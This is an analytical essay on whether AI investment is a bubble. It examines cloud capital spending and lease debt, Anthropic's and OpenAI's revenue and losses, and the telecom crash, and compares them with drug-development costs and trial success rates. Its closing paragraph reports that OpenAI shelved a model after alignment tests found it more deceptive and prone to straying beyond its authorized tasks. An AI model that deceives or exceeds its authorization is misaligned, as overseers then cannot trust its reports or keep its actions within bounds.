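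Goldman Sachs was more confident in October 2025. Its economists, quoted by Fortune (2025), estimated that productivity gains from AI in the United States would bring owners of capital revenue worth $8 trillion in today's money, plausibly between $5 trillion and $19 trillion. They also reassured investors that AI investment was below 1% of GDP, compared with 2% to 5% in earlier technology booms. Van Nieuwerburgh's September draft projected an average of about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. His October update lowered the investment by more than a tenth, which would still leave it at around 3%, within the range of the earlier booms. The $8 trillion is also a little less than the nearly $9 trillion he expects companies to spend. That spending is spread over eight years and is worth less when discounted, but Goldman's middle estimate still leaves little room for error.

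In a June 2026 paper, Jessica and Jonathan Wachter asked what companies must believe for their spending to be rational. The answer was expected long-run growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk. The US economy has grown at less than half that rate for decades. Whether this is a reason to call the spending a bubble depends on whether 7% growth is plausible.

### Cash, leases and debt

Until recently the big cloud companies could pay for data centres out of the profits of older businesses. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the combined capital expenditure of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He cites projections of more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time.

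Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, and companies use it to pay dividends, buy back shares and repay debt. Early in 2026, Dubach's blog post *AI Capex Arms Race* gave a projection of roughly $8 billion for Alphabet's free cash flow that year, down from $73 billion. Amazon's free cash flow over twelve months had already fallen to $11 billion, and the company planned to spend $200 billion on capital projects the following year. Mark Zandi, an economist at Moody's, told Pringle that revenue cannot keep paying for both infrastructure and shareholder returns (*AI investors face a 'looming math problem,' warns top economist*, 2026).

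Any company that invests heavily will have less cash left over, so falling free cash flow is not by itself a sign of a bubble. Borrowing changes who bears the risk. Lenders must be repaid with interest on fixed dates whether or not customers turn up, so weak demand that would only have lowered a rich company's profit can bankrupt a developer and spread losses to banks and funds.

Much of this borrowing is indirect. A separate company borrows to build a data centre, a cloud company signs a long lease, and the lenders rely on the rent for repayment. The debt does not appear in the cloud company's own accounts. Moody's found more than half a trillion dollars of data-centre leases that were not on the biggest technology companies' balance sheets, according to Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026).

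In *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, the technology writer Ed Zitron (2026) cites a much larger figure from a November Federal Reserve report, which puts off-balance-sheet arrangements at over $3 trillion. About $1 trillion of that is leases that have not started yet. The rest is contracts that companies must pay whether or not they use the service, and guarantees to cover a loss if a building or machine turns out to be worth less than its lenders assumed.

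Zitron then adds what the labs owe and reaches $4.6 trillion. That total counts some data centres twice, once as money a lab owes a cloud company and again as rent the cloud company owes a landlord. The companies will also get computing capacity for most of this money. The $3 trillion is better read as a measure of how hard it would be to stop building if demand fell.

His point about concentration is stronger. By his account, Microsoft earned about $34 billion from AI in its 2026 fiscal year, $24.1 billion of it from OpenAI, while spending about $115 billion on capital projects. OpenAI and Anthropic also account for more than $1 trillion of the future revenue that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have under contract. Some of the labs' money comes from the cloud companies as investment, so those companies are partly funding their own sales. Bernstein and Cummings say leaving out such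 revenue would widen the gap.

Anthropic's expansion is an example of this chain, with nearly $50 billion of debt behind it that Epoch AI identified. Roughly $35 billion pays for Google's AI chips, and the chip designer Broadcom has agreed to support much of that financing, under certain conditions, if Anthropic stops paying. Another $15.2 billion or so pays for data centres that Anthropic leases from Fluidstack, with similar support from Google. Lenders agreed to much of this debt early in 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged. So far their judgement looks good, but a failure at Anthropic would affect Broadcom, Google and a group of lenders at about the same time.

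### Zitron's case against the products

Bernstein and Cummings accept that AI services could be profitable if enough people bought them, but Zitron denies it. In *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI*, published in autumn 2025, he argued that every sale loses money for somebody in the supply chain. He cited a report that Cursor, a coding app, paid all its revenue to Anthropic for the models it used. The search company Perplexity had spent 164% of its 2024 revenue on Amazon's cloud service, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI had spent half its revenue on running models for customers and another three-quarters on training them.

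Zitron also rejected the usual reply that costs would come down. Newer models write out long intermediate text as they work through a problem, which takes a lot of computing, so the cost of an answer can rise even when the cost of each word falls. He thought the labs would eventually have to charge customers for all their usage, and that few customers would accept that.

Events since then have contradicted Zitron's main points. Most of Anthropic's revenue now comes from customers who pay by use. He had also written that the pattern of losses across the industry suggested margins could not be improved, but Anthropic's estimated gross margin rose steeply between 2024 and 2025, and the company made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026.

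Doubts about what customers get for their money have held up better. In October, Moore (2026) reported in *Top economist warns AI is giving 'zero financial payoff' to many firms* that large American companies outside technology were pulling back on AI spending. Bernstein and Cummings add that AT&T and other large firms are moving some work to open-source models, which are free to download. If this spreads, the labs could have healthy margins but too few sales to fill the data centres.

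### What share prices add

Anthropic's IPO gave outsiders a daily share price for a frontier lab. The company raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and closed just above $97.

Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, valued the company at $1.3 trillion at that close. Oreskovic gave a higher value, $1.5 trillion, at the lower issue price of $83, so the two figures must be based on different share counts. Bhuiyan's figure implies about 13 billion shares and Oreskovic's about 18 billion, probably because the latter includes employees' options and other rights to shares. On the larger count, the closing price values Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion.

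Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the nine months to September. Adding an estimate for the last quarter of 2025 brings its revenue over the previous twelve months to about $35 billion, so investors paid 37 times trailing revenue on the smaller share count and 50 times on the larger. Because revenue is growing so fast, the multiples fall by about half, to 19 and 26, when measured against annualized third-quarter revenue.

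The price is easier to judge by the revenue it would require. If Anthropic keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, a value of $1.3 trillion at 25 times yearly profit requires about $208 billion of revenue a year. That is three times the third-quarter pace, or four times using the larger share count. Anthropic could reach this soon if it kept growing at close to its recent rate. The profit margin is more doubtful, since the company made a small operating loss over those nine months. Research Affiliates says there is thin evidence that labs will capture AI's economic gains.

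Meanwhile, AI shares as a group were falling. The Nasdaq Composite, which technology companies dominate, dropped 5.5% on November 5 and ended about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, November 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, December 2026). After another drop on December 4, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*, December 2026).

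It is tempting to take this as the bubble bursting. A standard formula for the price of a share shows why it might not be:

price = next year's payout / (required return − growth rate)

Suppose a company will pay out $1 next year and investors expect the payout to grow 7% a year from then on. If they require a return of 10%, the share is worth $33.33. If they start to require 11%, it is worth $25, a quarter less, even though they expect the same payouts. The price falls by the same amount if the required return stays at 10% and expected growth drops to 6%. An outsider who sees only the price can't tell whether the required return rose or expected growth fell.

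*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) linked the fall in tech stocks to worries about financing and returns, but also to the chance that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a scandal the following week, and *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) counted this among the reasons for the poor mood. Neither the election nor the scandal is much evidence of whether customers will pay for AI.

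A fall in price shows that some investors paid more than others will now pay. It shows a bubble only if later earnings turn out too low to justify the earlier price, which takes years to learn. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value after 1999, and buyers at the peak waited about ten years to get their money back, even though the company became one of the largest in the world. Zandi makes the same point about the internet as a whole, which was as important as investors had believed, though many of them still lost a lot of money.

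### Where the drug comparison comes in

Defenders of AI spending use the comparison with drug companies to explain why research loses money before it makes any. That explanation is relevant to Bernstein and Cummings's argument that OpenAI and Anthropic each lost at least $1.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, more than double Uber's rate in 2016. It isn't relevant to their required-revenue calculation, the cloud companies' debts or the multiple that investors paid for Anthropic.

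The comparison with drug development also does not address Zitron's argument about the cost of running models, since pills are cheap to make. The wait before the first sale is shorter for a data centre than for a drug, and the data centre's chips start to age on the day they are switched on.

The comparison can matter indirectly for data centres, because the labs rent them. If the labs' research earns the returns Amodei expects, they can keep paying the rent, which removes a large part of the cloud companies' risk. If it doesn't, the labs' early losses hurt the cloud companies too.

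## Whether the labs have a long wait for revenue

People who excuse AI labs' losses by comparing them to drug companies are usually thinking of the long wait before a drug's first sale. Some AI companies, including Safe Superintelligence, have sold nothing yet, but OpenAI and Anthropic already sell products. Anthropic was founded in early 2021 and began selling its Claude models in March 2023, about two years later. OpenAI started as a non-profit research lab in December 2015 and launched its first commercial product in June 2020, four and a half years later, which is still less than half the usual time for a drug.

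### Anthropic's accounts

The table gives the revenue in Anthropic's 2026 prospectus. Because the periods differ in length, the last column converts each to a monthly average.

| Period | Revenue | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $3.4 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | $32 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $380 million |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $2.7 billion |
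| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $5.7 billion |

These figures are well below the $100 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024 that Amodei gave Collison, probably because he was quoting year-end run rates. His claim of roughly tenfold growth still holds, since reported revenue grew more than ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025.

Losses grew too at first. Anthropic's operating loss more than doubled in 2025, to over $8 billion, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese account of Reuters' reporting on the draft prospectus. That is more than $1.70 for every dollar of sales. The loss fell to about 35 cents per dollar of sales in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic then made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million, about 3 cents per dollar, in the third. The second quarter was its only profitable one in the past seven, according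 to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

The cash figures are more favourable. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, notes that Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital projects in the first half of 2026. Subtracting that from its operating cash flow of $3.93 billion leaves about $3.45 billion, although some of this was owed on bills not yet due. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion since its founding and still has $131 billion, so it has used only about $10 billion of investors' money. Tully counts $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, which would put the amount used nearer $19 billion.

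The net loss for the nine months to September was $104 billion, but only about 1% of that was an operating loss. Most of the rest came from revaluing the convertible notes.

Suppose a lab borrows $1 billion and lets the lender take 100 million shares instead of repayment. At $10 a share, those shares are worth $1 billion. If the price rises to $50, the lender's claim is worth $5 billion, and the lab has to report the extra $4 billion as a loss, though no cash leaves the company. If the lender takes the shares, the debt disappears, and the existing owners have a smaller stake in a more valuable company.

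The loss reflects a real cost to those owners, who in effect sold shares for $10 that later sold for $50. Mowshowitz considers the notes already converted in practice, so such charges should mostly stop.

### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has not published its accounts, but Zitron (2026) reported them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, using audited documents that the *Financial Times* verified. The accounts break down the costs behind the headline loss.

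| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

Research is by far the largest cost, which fits the defenders' argument. But even without any research spending, OpenAI would have lost about $1.7 billion in 2025. Altman told reporters that August that OpenAI would be very profitable if it didn't pay for training. His claim is inconsistent with the full-year accounts unless he was also leaving out some marketing or staff costs.

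The accounts also allow a rough test of whether the research paid off. OpenAI had $5.57 billion left in 2025 after the cost of revenue. If research earns its return a year later, as in Amodei's example, that is 71 cents for each dollar spent on research in 2024. By the growth rule, a lab with that return would keep losing money even if its spending levelled off. But a one-year wait may be too short, because some of the 2024 research probably still helps to sell models in 2026.

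OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, but fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue.

The adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion that OpenAI paid staff in shares that quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. With share pay included, the loss was about $13.5 billion, or $1.35 per dollar of revenue. The 2025 loss of $1.60 per dollar already included share pay, so the adjusted figures overstate the improvement since then.

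In the same quarter, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% and OpenAI's was −109%. The two companies had lost similar amounts per dollar of revenue in 2025, so for at least one of them, a year of heavy losses was a poor predictor of the next year's results.

The two companies count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company's marketplace, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue and records the cloud company's cut as a selling cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. In 2025 the cloud companies' cut was about $351 million, so deducting it would have lowered Anthropic's revenue by less than 8%. A similar correction in the third quarter of 2026 would leave Anthropic's revenue well ahead of OpenAI's.

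### The report that OpenAI has stalled

The claim that OpenAI's revenue has stopped growing comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report of December 3, 2026, which relied on unnamed sources. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) and many other articles repeated it. OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. It was also about 20% below OpenAI's own forecast, which implies the company had expected around $62 billion. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) reports that only one of the *Journal*'s sources gave the 20% figure.

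The starting point is better established, since OpenAI itself told investors that its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected published figures of about $70 billion to $50 billion. Comparing the old and new figures can make the stall look like a collapse in sales that did not happen.

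A run rate of $50 billion is about $4.2 billion a month, while OpenAI averaged $3.3 billion a month over the third quarter. If sales stay flat until the end of December, fourth-quarter revenue will be $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third, even though monthly sales will not have grown since September.

The sources blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, but that can't explain why October was also flat, because the model came out in November. Two months is a short time to judge a company whose revenue had almost tripled in a year. The stall is still worrying because OpenAI loses more than a dollar on each dollar of sales, and the case for accepting such losses depends on growth.

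### How drug sales build after launch

Drug companies usually wait for revenue even after a drug is approved. Doctors have to hear about the drug and come to trust it. In the United States, each insurer decides whether to pay for it, which often takes months. Sales of a drug for a long-term illness then build up patient by patient.

If 1,000 people start taking a drug every month and each stays on it for three years, the company has 12,000 patients after one year, 24,000 after two and 36,000 after three. From then on, people stop taking the drug as fast as new ones start, so sales level off. Real drugs often grow for longer because more doctors prescribe them each year. Their yearly sales commonly peak between five and ten years after launch.

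The fastest launches avoid most of this delay. Gilead's Sovaldi cured most hepatitis C patients in about twelve weeks, and many diagnosed patients were already waiting for it when US regulators approved it in December 2013. Governments ordered Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine before regulators had authorized it. The table compares the companies' reported sales with Anthropic's.

| Year of sales | Gilead's hepatitis C drugs (from 2014) | Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine (from 2021) | Anthropic (from 2023) |
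|---|---|---|---|
| First | $12.4 billion | $36.8 billion | $41 million |
| Second | $19.1 billion | $37.8 billion | $386 million |
| Third | $14.8 billion | $11.2 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Fourth | $9.1 billion | $5.4 billion | $33.2 billion in nine months |

Both drug companies earned far more than Anthropic in their first two years. Their sales then fell because cured hepatitis patients didn't need another course, rival drugs pushed prices down, and most people stopped getting vaccinated so often. Sales of a typical drug grow more slowly at first and don't fall as quickly.

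The long wait in these cases came before the launch. Chemists first made Sovaldi's active ingredient in 2007, six years before approval. BioNTech developed its vaccine in less than a year, but the company was founded in 2008 and had no approved product for its first twelve years.

AI sales can grow faster than drug sales because a lab does not need a regulator's approval or an insurer's agreement, and because a customer can multiply its use at any time, while a patient takes a fixed dose. A company that likes a coding assistant can give it to every programmer within a week and then assign it longer tasks. The company can also halve its use when budgets are tight, which few patients would do with a medicine that works.

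### What early sales rule out

The accounts show that both labs have had substantial sales for more than two years, so their losses can't be explained by having nothing to sell yet. Defenders can still attribute the losses to spending that is growing faster than returns, as Amodei does, but they then have to show that the returns are good.

AI labs face a harder test than young biotech firms do. Before its drug is approved, a biotech firm's accounts show almost nothing but costs, so investors have to judge the science. A lab's accounts also show what customers pay and, to some extent, what it costs to serve them. Outsiders can therefore ask why OpenAI still lost more than a dollar for every dollar of sales in its seventh year of selling products, while Anthropic came close to breaking even in its fourth.

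The accounts also show that the labs are selling more than promises. Tully reports that 11,900 businesses now each pay Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. These customers have presumably found some use for the product, even if not all of them will profit from it. Anyone who expects the labs to fail has to explain why these customers will leave or why serving them will be unprofitable.

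### How secure the revenue is

Because most of Anthropic's revenue is usage-based, its customers can leave easily. At the end of June they had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future services (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). That is less than three months of sales at the second quarter's pace, while Anthropic has committed to buying compute for many years. It is trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

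The cost of serving customers is harder to establish. Kahn puts it at $2.4 billion for the first half of the year, or 15 cents per dollar of revenue, which would mean a gross margin of about 85%. Epoch AI estimated a margin of 40% for 2025. A rise that steep is possible, but the margin depends partly on how a lab divides the cost of machines that can be used for both customers and research. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion for research compute, more than the $8.95 billion that Franzen reports for all of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, so the two figures can't have been calculated on the same basis.

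A safer comparison is between revenue and total compute spending. According to Tully, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue has therefore grown much faster than Anthropic's largest expense, though these figures don't show what an individual answer costs.

### A few large customers, some of them investors

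Two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. The prospectus does not name them. According to 程, some investors had earlier guessed that Anthropic's two largest customers were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. If so, the risk is greater than the percentages suggest, because both tools also offer rival labs' models and users can switch with a click.

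Sales through cloud marketplaces made up 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, up from 11% in 2023. Amazon and Google run two of the largest marketplaces. They also invest in Anthropic, supply its compute and sell competing models. They could favour their own models, but they would lose fees and annoy customers. The buyers on these marketplaces are mostly independent companies, so most of the 47% is not investors' money coming back as sales.

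Some of OpenAI's revenue comes from companies that own part of it. In 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank paid it $867 million and Microsoft paid it $303 million, according to OpenAI's accounts. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that these payments made up 9% of OpenAI's revenue. Even without them, revenue would have more than tripled that year. OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft were much larger, at $17.2 billion, about half of everything it spent.

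### What the third quarter means

Some slowing is inevitable as a company gets larger, but Anthropic also added less revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, $5.4 billion compared with $6.9 billion. Lower prices explain very little of the slowdown. Without the $600 million of price cuts and discounts that Nolan reported, revenue would have grown by about 51% instead of 47%, still far below the second quarter's 144%.

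Competition probably accounts for more. OpenAI's growth rose from 18% to nearly 50% in the same quarter, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report, attributes partly to aggressive price cuts. Together the two labs added about $8.7 billion of revenue in the third quarter, up from $7.9 billion in the second, so demand for AI was still growing in dollar terms, but OpenAI took a larger share of the increase.

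This is reassuring for data-centre owners, who mostly need somebody to rent their machines, but less so for the labs' investors. If the labs have to keep cutting prices to hold their customers, their revenue will rise only if usage grows faster than prices fall.

### Telecom companies around 2000

Real and rapidly growing demand does not protect investors, as telecom companies found in the late 1990s. Global Crossing, founded in 1997, laid fibre-optic cables under the oceans to carry telephone calls and internet traffic. Its revenue was about $400 million in 1998, $1.7 billion in 1999 and $3.8 billion in 2000, although part of the growth came from buying Frontier, an established long-distance company. At its peak, investors valued it at over $40 billion. In January 2002 it filed for bankruptcy with about $12 billion of debt.

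Its customers had stayed, and internet traffic roughly doubled every year during this period, but many in the industry believed that it was doubling every hundred days and built for that rate. Several companies laid cables along the same routes. New equipment also multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground by allowing a single strand of fibre to carry many signals at once, each on a different colour of light.

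Companies had far more capacity than traffic, so they cut prices to win customers. A company whose traffic doubles while its price per unit falls by two-thirds takes in a third less money, and it still owes the same interest. Companies that had borrowed against the old prices could not repay their lenders, no matter how many customers they added.

Some of the revenue was also weaker than it looked. Global Crossing and its rival Qwest sold each other network capacity and counted the sales as revenue. The equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent customers money to buy their products, then lost much of it when the customers failed.

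Most of the telecom companies' new fibre lay unused, whereas customers currently want more AI capacity than cloud companies can supply. But the telecom companies had also seen shortages a few years before the crash, which encouraged them to build. Global Crossing's cables kept carrying traffic after its bankruptcy, but the original shareholders got nothing. A Singapore company bought 61.5% of the business for $250 million in December 2003.

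## How each industry learns that a project has failed

Global Crossing's owners learned that they had built too much only after they had laid the undersea cables. A drug company usually learns of a failure sooner, because it tests a candidate drug in stages and can stop paying after any of them. AI labs test their models too, but no test lets them predict whether customers will pay enough to cover the cost. Investors in drug companies and AI labs can therefore see similar early losses while taking very different risks.

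### The odds at each phase

*Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) used 406,038 trial records covering more than 21,000 compounds between 2000 and 2015. An algorithm followed each drug, for each disease, from one phase to the next. The share of programmes entering Phase 1 that ended in approval was 13.8% overall, 3.4% for cancer drugs and 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases.

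These rates depend on how researchers treat gaps in the records. If a drug had Phase 1 and Phase 3 trials but no recorded Phase 2, Wong and colleagues assumed that it had passed Phase 2. Counting only the steps that appear in the records, as earlier researchers did, gives a rate of 6.9% from the same data.

Newer figures are lower. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports success rates for 2014 to 2023 of 47% in Phase 1, 28% in Phase 2, 55% in Phase 3 and 92% in the regulator's review. The table shows a drug's chance of approval as it enters each phase, calculated by multiplying the success rates of the remaining steps.

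| Drug enters | Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 | Norstella, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 13.8% | 6.7% |
| Phase 2 | 21% | 14% |
| Phase 3 | 59% | 51% |

The 21% differs from the 35.1% printed in Wong and colleagues' summary row, which repeats the infectious-disease figure by mistake. A rate of 21% fits the rest of their results.

Some of the decline since then may be good news. Norstella attributes part of it to biomarkers, which are measurable signs in the body, such as the level of a protein. They can show early that a drug is not having its intended effect, and a company that stops for this reason avoids paying for larger trials. The fall in Phase 3 success is harder to see as good news, because failures there cost the most.

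IQVIA's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* used another measure, a composite success rate based on the phases that companies completed in 2023, and reported a rate of 10.8%. Roland (2026) wrote in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that industry-wide success rates did not change in 2025, while development times returned to their longest of the past decade.

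So far, AI has improved a drug's odds only in Phase 1. Roland reports that AI-assisted drugs at small companies passed Phase 1 75% of the time but did no better than comparable drugs in Phase 2, though the sample is small. Santoro (2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis with a similar pattern, in which 80% to 90% passed Phase 1 and about 40% passed Phase 2. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 tests whether the idea about the disease was right, so a well-designed molecule will still fail if that idea is wrong.

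### Why most failures are cheap

Suppose a drug has to pass three stages, which cost $10 million, $30 million and $100 million. Its chance of passing is 60% at the first stage, 40% at the second and 60% at the third. The company pays for a stage only if the drug has passed the one before.

| Outcome | Chance | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the first stage | 40% | $10 million |
| Fails the second stage | 36% | $40 million |
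| Fails the third stage | 9.6% | $140 million |
| Passes all three | 14.4% | $140 million |

The company always pays for the first stage, pays for the second 60% of the time and pays for the third 24% of the time, so its expected spending is

10 + 0.6 × 30 + 0.24 × 100 = $52 million

Taking a candidate through all three stages costs $140 million, but more than three-quarters of candidates never reach the expensive stage. The company therefore spends an average of $52 million per candidate. Since 14.4% of candidates succeed, it spends an average of $361 million per success. If it had to pay for all three stages in advance, that figure would be $972 million.

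The timing of payments can determine whether a project is worth starting. If an approved drug is worth $500 million, a candidate with a 14.4% chance of approval is worth $72 million on average. The company would gain an average of $20 million per candidate by paying in stages, but lose $68 million by paying in advance.

Expected spending also depends on the order of the tests. If the $100 million stage came first and the $10 million stage last, expected spending would be about $120 million, even though the company could still stop after any failure.

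Real drugs follow this pattern. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimated that an average drug costs $11.8 million before human trials, $7.1 million in Phase 1, $21.0 million in Phase 2, $89.3 million in Phase 3 and $2.6 million for the regulator's review. A drug that goes through every step therefore costs about $132 million, but with the paper's odds of success at each step, the average candidate costs only about $39 million before it fails or wins approval.

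A large company can also spread the risk over many drugs. If each drug has a 14.4% chance of success, a company with ten candidates has a 79% chance of at least one success, and one with twenty has a 96% chance. This works because one drug's failure usually has little bearing on another's chances, unless both rely on the same idea about a disease.

### What an approved drug costs

Published estimates of the average cost of developing an approved drug range from under $1 billion to almost $3 billion. Much of the difference comes from whose figures the researchers used.

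*Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) surveyed 10 drug companies about 106 randomly chosen drugs, but outsiders could not check the answers. *The 2016 Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs* (Love, 2016), a critical briefing note, described the three researchers as industry consultants. LSE's *Average cost of developing a new drug* noted that most earlier estimates relied on confidential data that companies gave to researchers with financial ties to the industry.

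Later researchers looked for data that did not depend on companies' cooperation. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020), in *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed*, searched the reports that listed companies file with the US securities regulator and found usable costs for 63 of the 355 new drugs that US regulators approved between 2009 and 2018. Many large companies don't report spending drug by drug, so the sample over-represents smaller firms and drugs for rare diseases.

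Sertkaya and colleagues used the prices in thousands of actual trial contracts to find the cost per patient, then multiplied it by the usual number of patients and trials. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in the RAND study *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, started instead from the total research spending of 268 companies. They compared it with the amount of trial activity and found that each month a patient spent in a trial was associated with about $6,500 of spending. They then applied that rate to the trials of 38 drugs approved in 2019.

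| Study | Source of the costs | Cost of capital | Mean cost | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | Survey of 10 companies | 10.5% | $2.56 billion | Not given |
| Wouters and colleagues | Company filings, drug by drug | 10.5% | $1.56 billion | $1.14 billion |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | Trial contracts | 11% | $879 million | Not given |
| Mulcahy and colleagues | Company filings, total spending | 8.1% | $1.31 billion | $708 million |

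The figures use dollars from different years, 2013 to 2019, but that explains little of the gap. The choice between mean and median matters more, because a few drugs cost far more than the rest. Leaving out two of the 38 drugs lowered Mulcahy and colleagues' mean from $1.31 billion to $950 million.

All four studies add the cost of failed drugs to the cost of successful ones. Wouters and colleagues did this by dividing each year's spending by the drug's chance of approval at that point. With a 13.8% chance of approval, $10 million of Phase 1 spending becomes about $72 million, because roughly six drugs fail for each one that succeeds. In Sertkaya and colleagues' study, including failures raises the average cost from $173 million to $516 million.

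An error in the assumed success rate can therefore change the cost estimate considerably. Wouters and colleagues first used a misprinted success rate of 35.1% for drugs in Phase 2 and got a median cost of $985 million, the figure in LSE's announcement. Their 2022 correction uses 21.0%, and the median is 16% higher.

The last adjustment is for the cost of capital. The studies increase each sum by the required return for every year until approval:

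cost at approval = spending × (1 + r)^years

At an annual rate of 10.5%, $100 million counts as $271 million if spent ten years before approval and $110.5 million if spent one year before. The cost of waiting makes up 45% of DiMasi and colleagues' total and 41% of Sertkaya and colleagues'. *R&D Costs of New Medicines*, a review of cost studies, found shares of 33% to 51% in four of them. When Mulcahy and colleagues raised the annual rate from 6% to 11%, their mean cost estimate rose from $1.18 billion to $1.51 billion.

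Early research becomes much more expensive under this method, because most of the money goes to drugs that fail and the company waits longest for a return on the rest. According to Sertkaya and colleagues, work before human trials is 6.8% of the cash cost of a successful drug, 27% after counting failures, and 40% after also counting the wait. Marginal Revolution's *Where are the trillion dollar biotech companies?* quotes the biotech writer Lada Nuzhna, who puts clinical work at 80% of the cost of a drug. That is plausible for cash costs but too high after adding ten years of required returns on the early spending.

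Waiting for a return adds much less to an AI lab's costs than to a drug company's. At a 10.5% cost of capital, the wait adds about a tenth to a model's cost if the model earns its money back a year after training. A ten-year wait almost triples the cost of a drug's earliest research.

### What drug research earns

Deloitte's *Measuring the return from pharmaceutical innovation* (2026) forecasts the rate of return on the late-stage drugs of 20 of the largest companies. Its estimate for 2025 is 7.0%, up from 1.2% in 2022. Without the new GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes, it would be 2.9%. Three-quarters of the companies have returns below the average, so a few companies account for much of it. Deloitte warned in *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns* of a "bubble" effect from the industry's reliance on GLP-1 drugs.

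Drug investors require a return of 8.1% to 14.5% a year after inflation, according to estimates cited by Sertkaya and colleagues. By that standard, the average large company's research does not earn enough even in a good year. Deloitte's figures depend on sales forecasts and could turn out to be too low. But they weaken the argument that AI losses are acceptable because drug companies also spend for years before they earn, since early losses can be normal in an industry whose research is, on average, a poor investment.

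### How a model fails

Training a large model rarely fails outright, because the lab tries out its ideas on small models first. Engineers can monitor the training, and if something goes wrong, they can usually return to a saved copy and continue. The lab nearly always ends up with a working model, often better than its predecessor.

These small experiments resemble drug development in that the lab rejects most bad ideas cheaply. But they show only whether an idea improves the model, not whether the model will sell. Before a Phase 3 trial, a company names the result it is looking for, and everyone can see whether the drug achieved it. Patients with the disease are already waiting for a drug that works, so the trial also settles much of the question of whether the drug will sell.

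A lab's closest equivalent to a failed drug trial is a model that it finishes and then shelves. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in September. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

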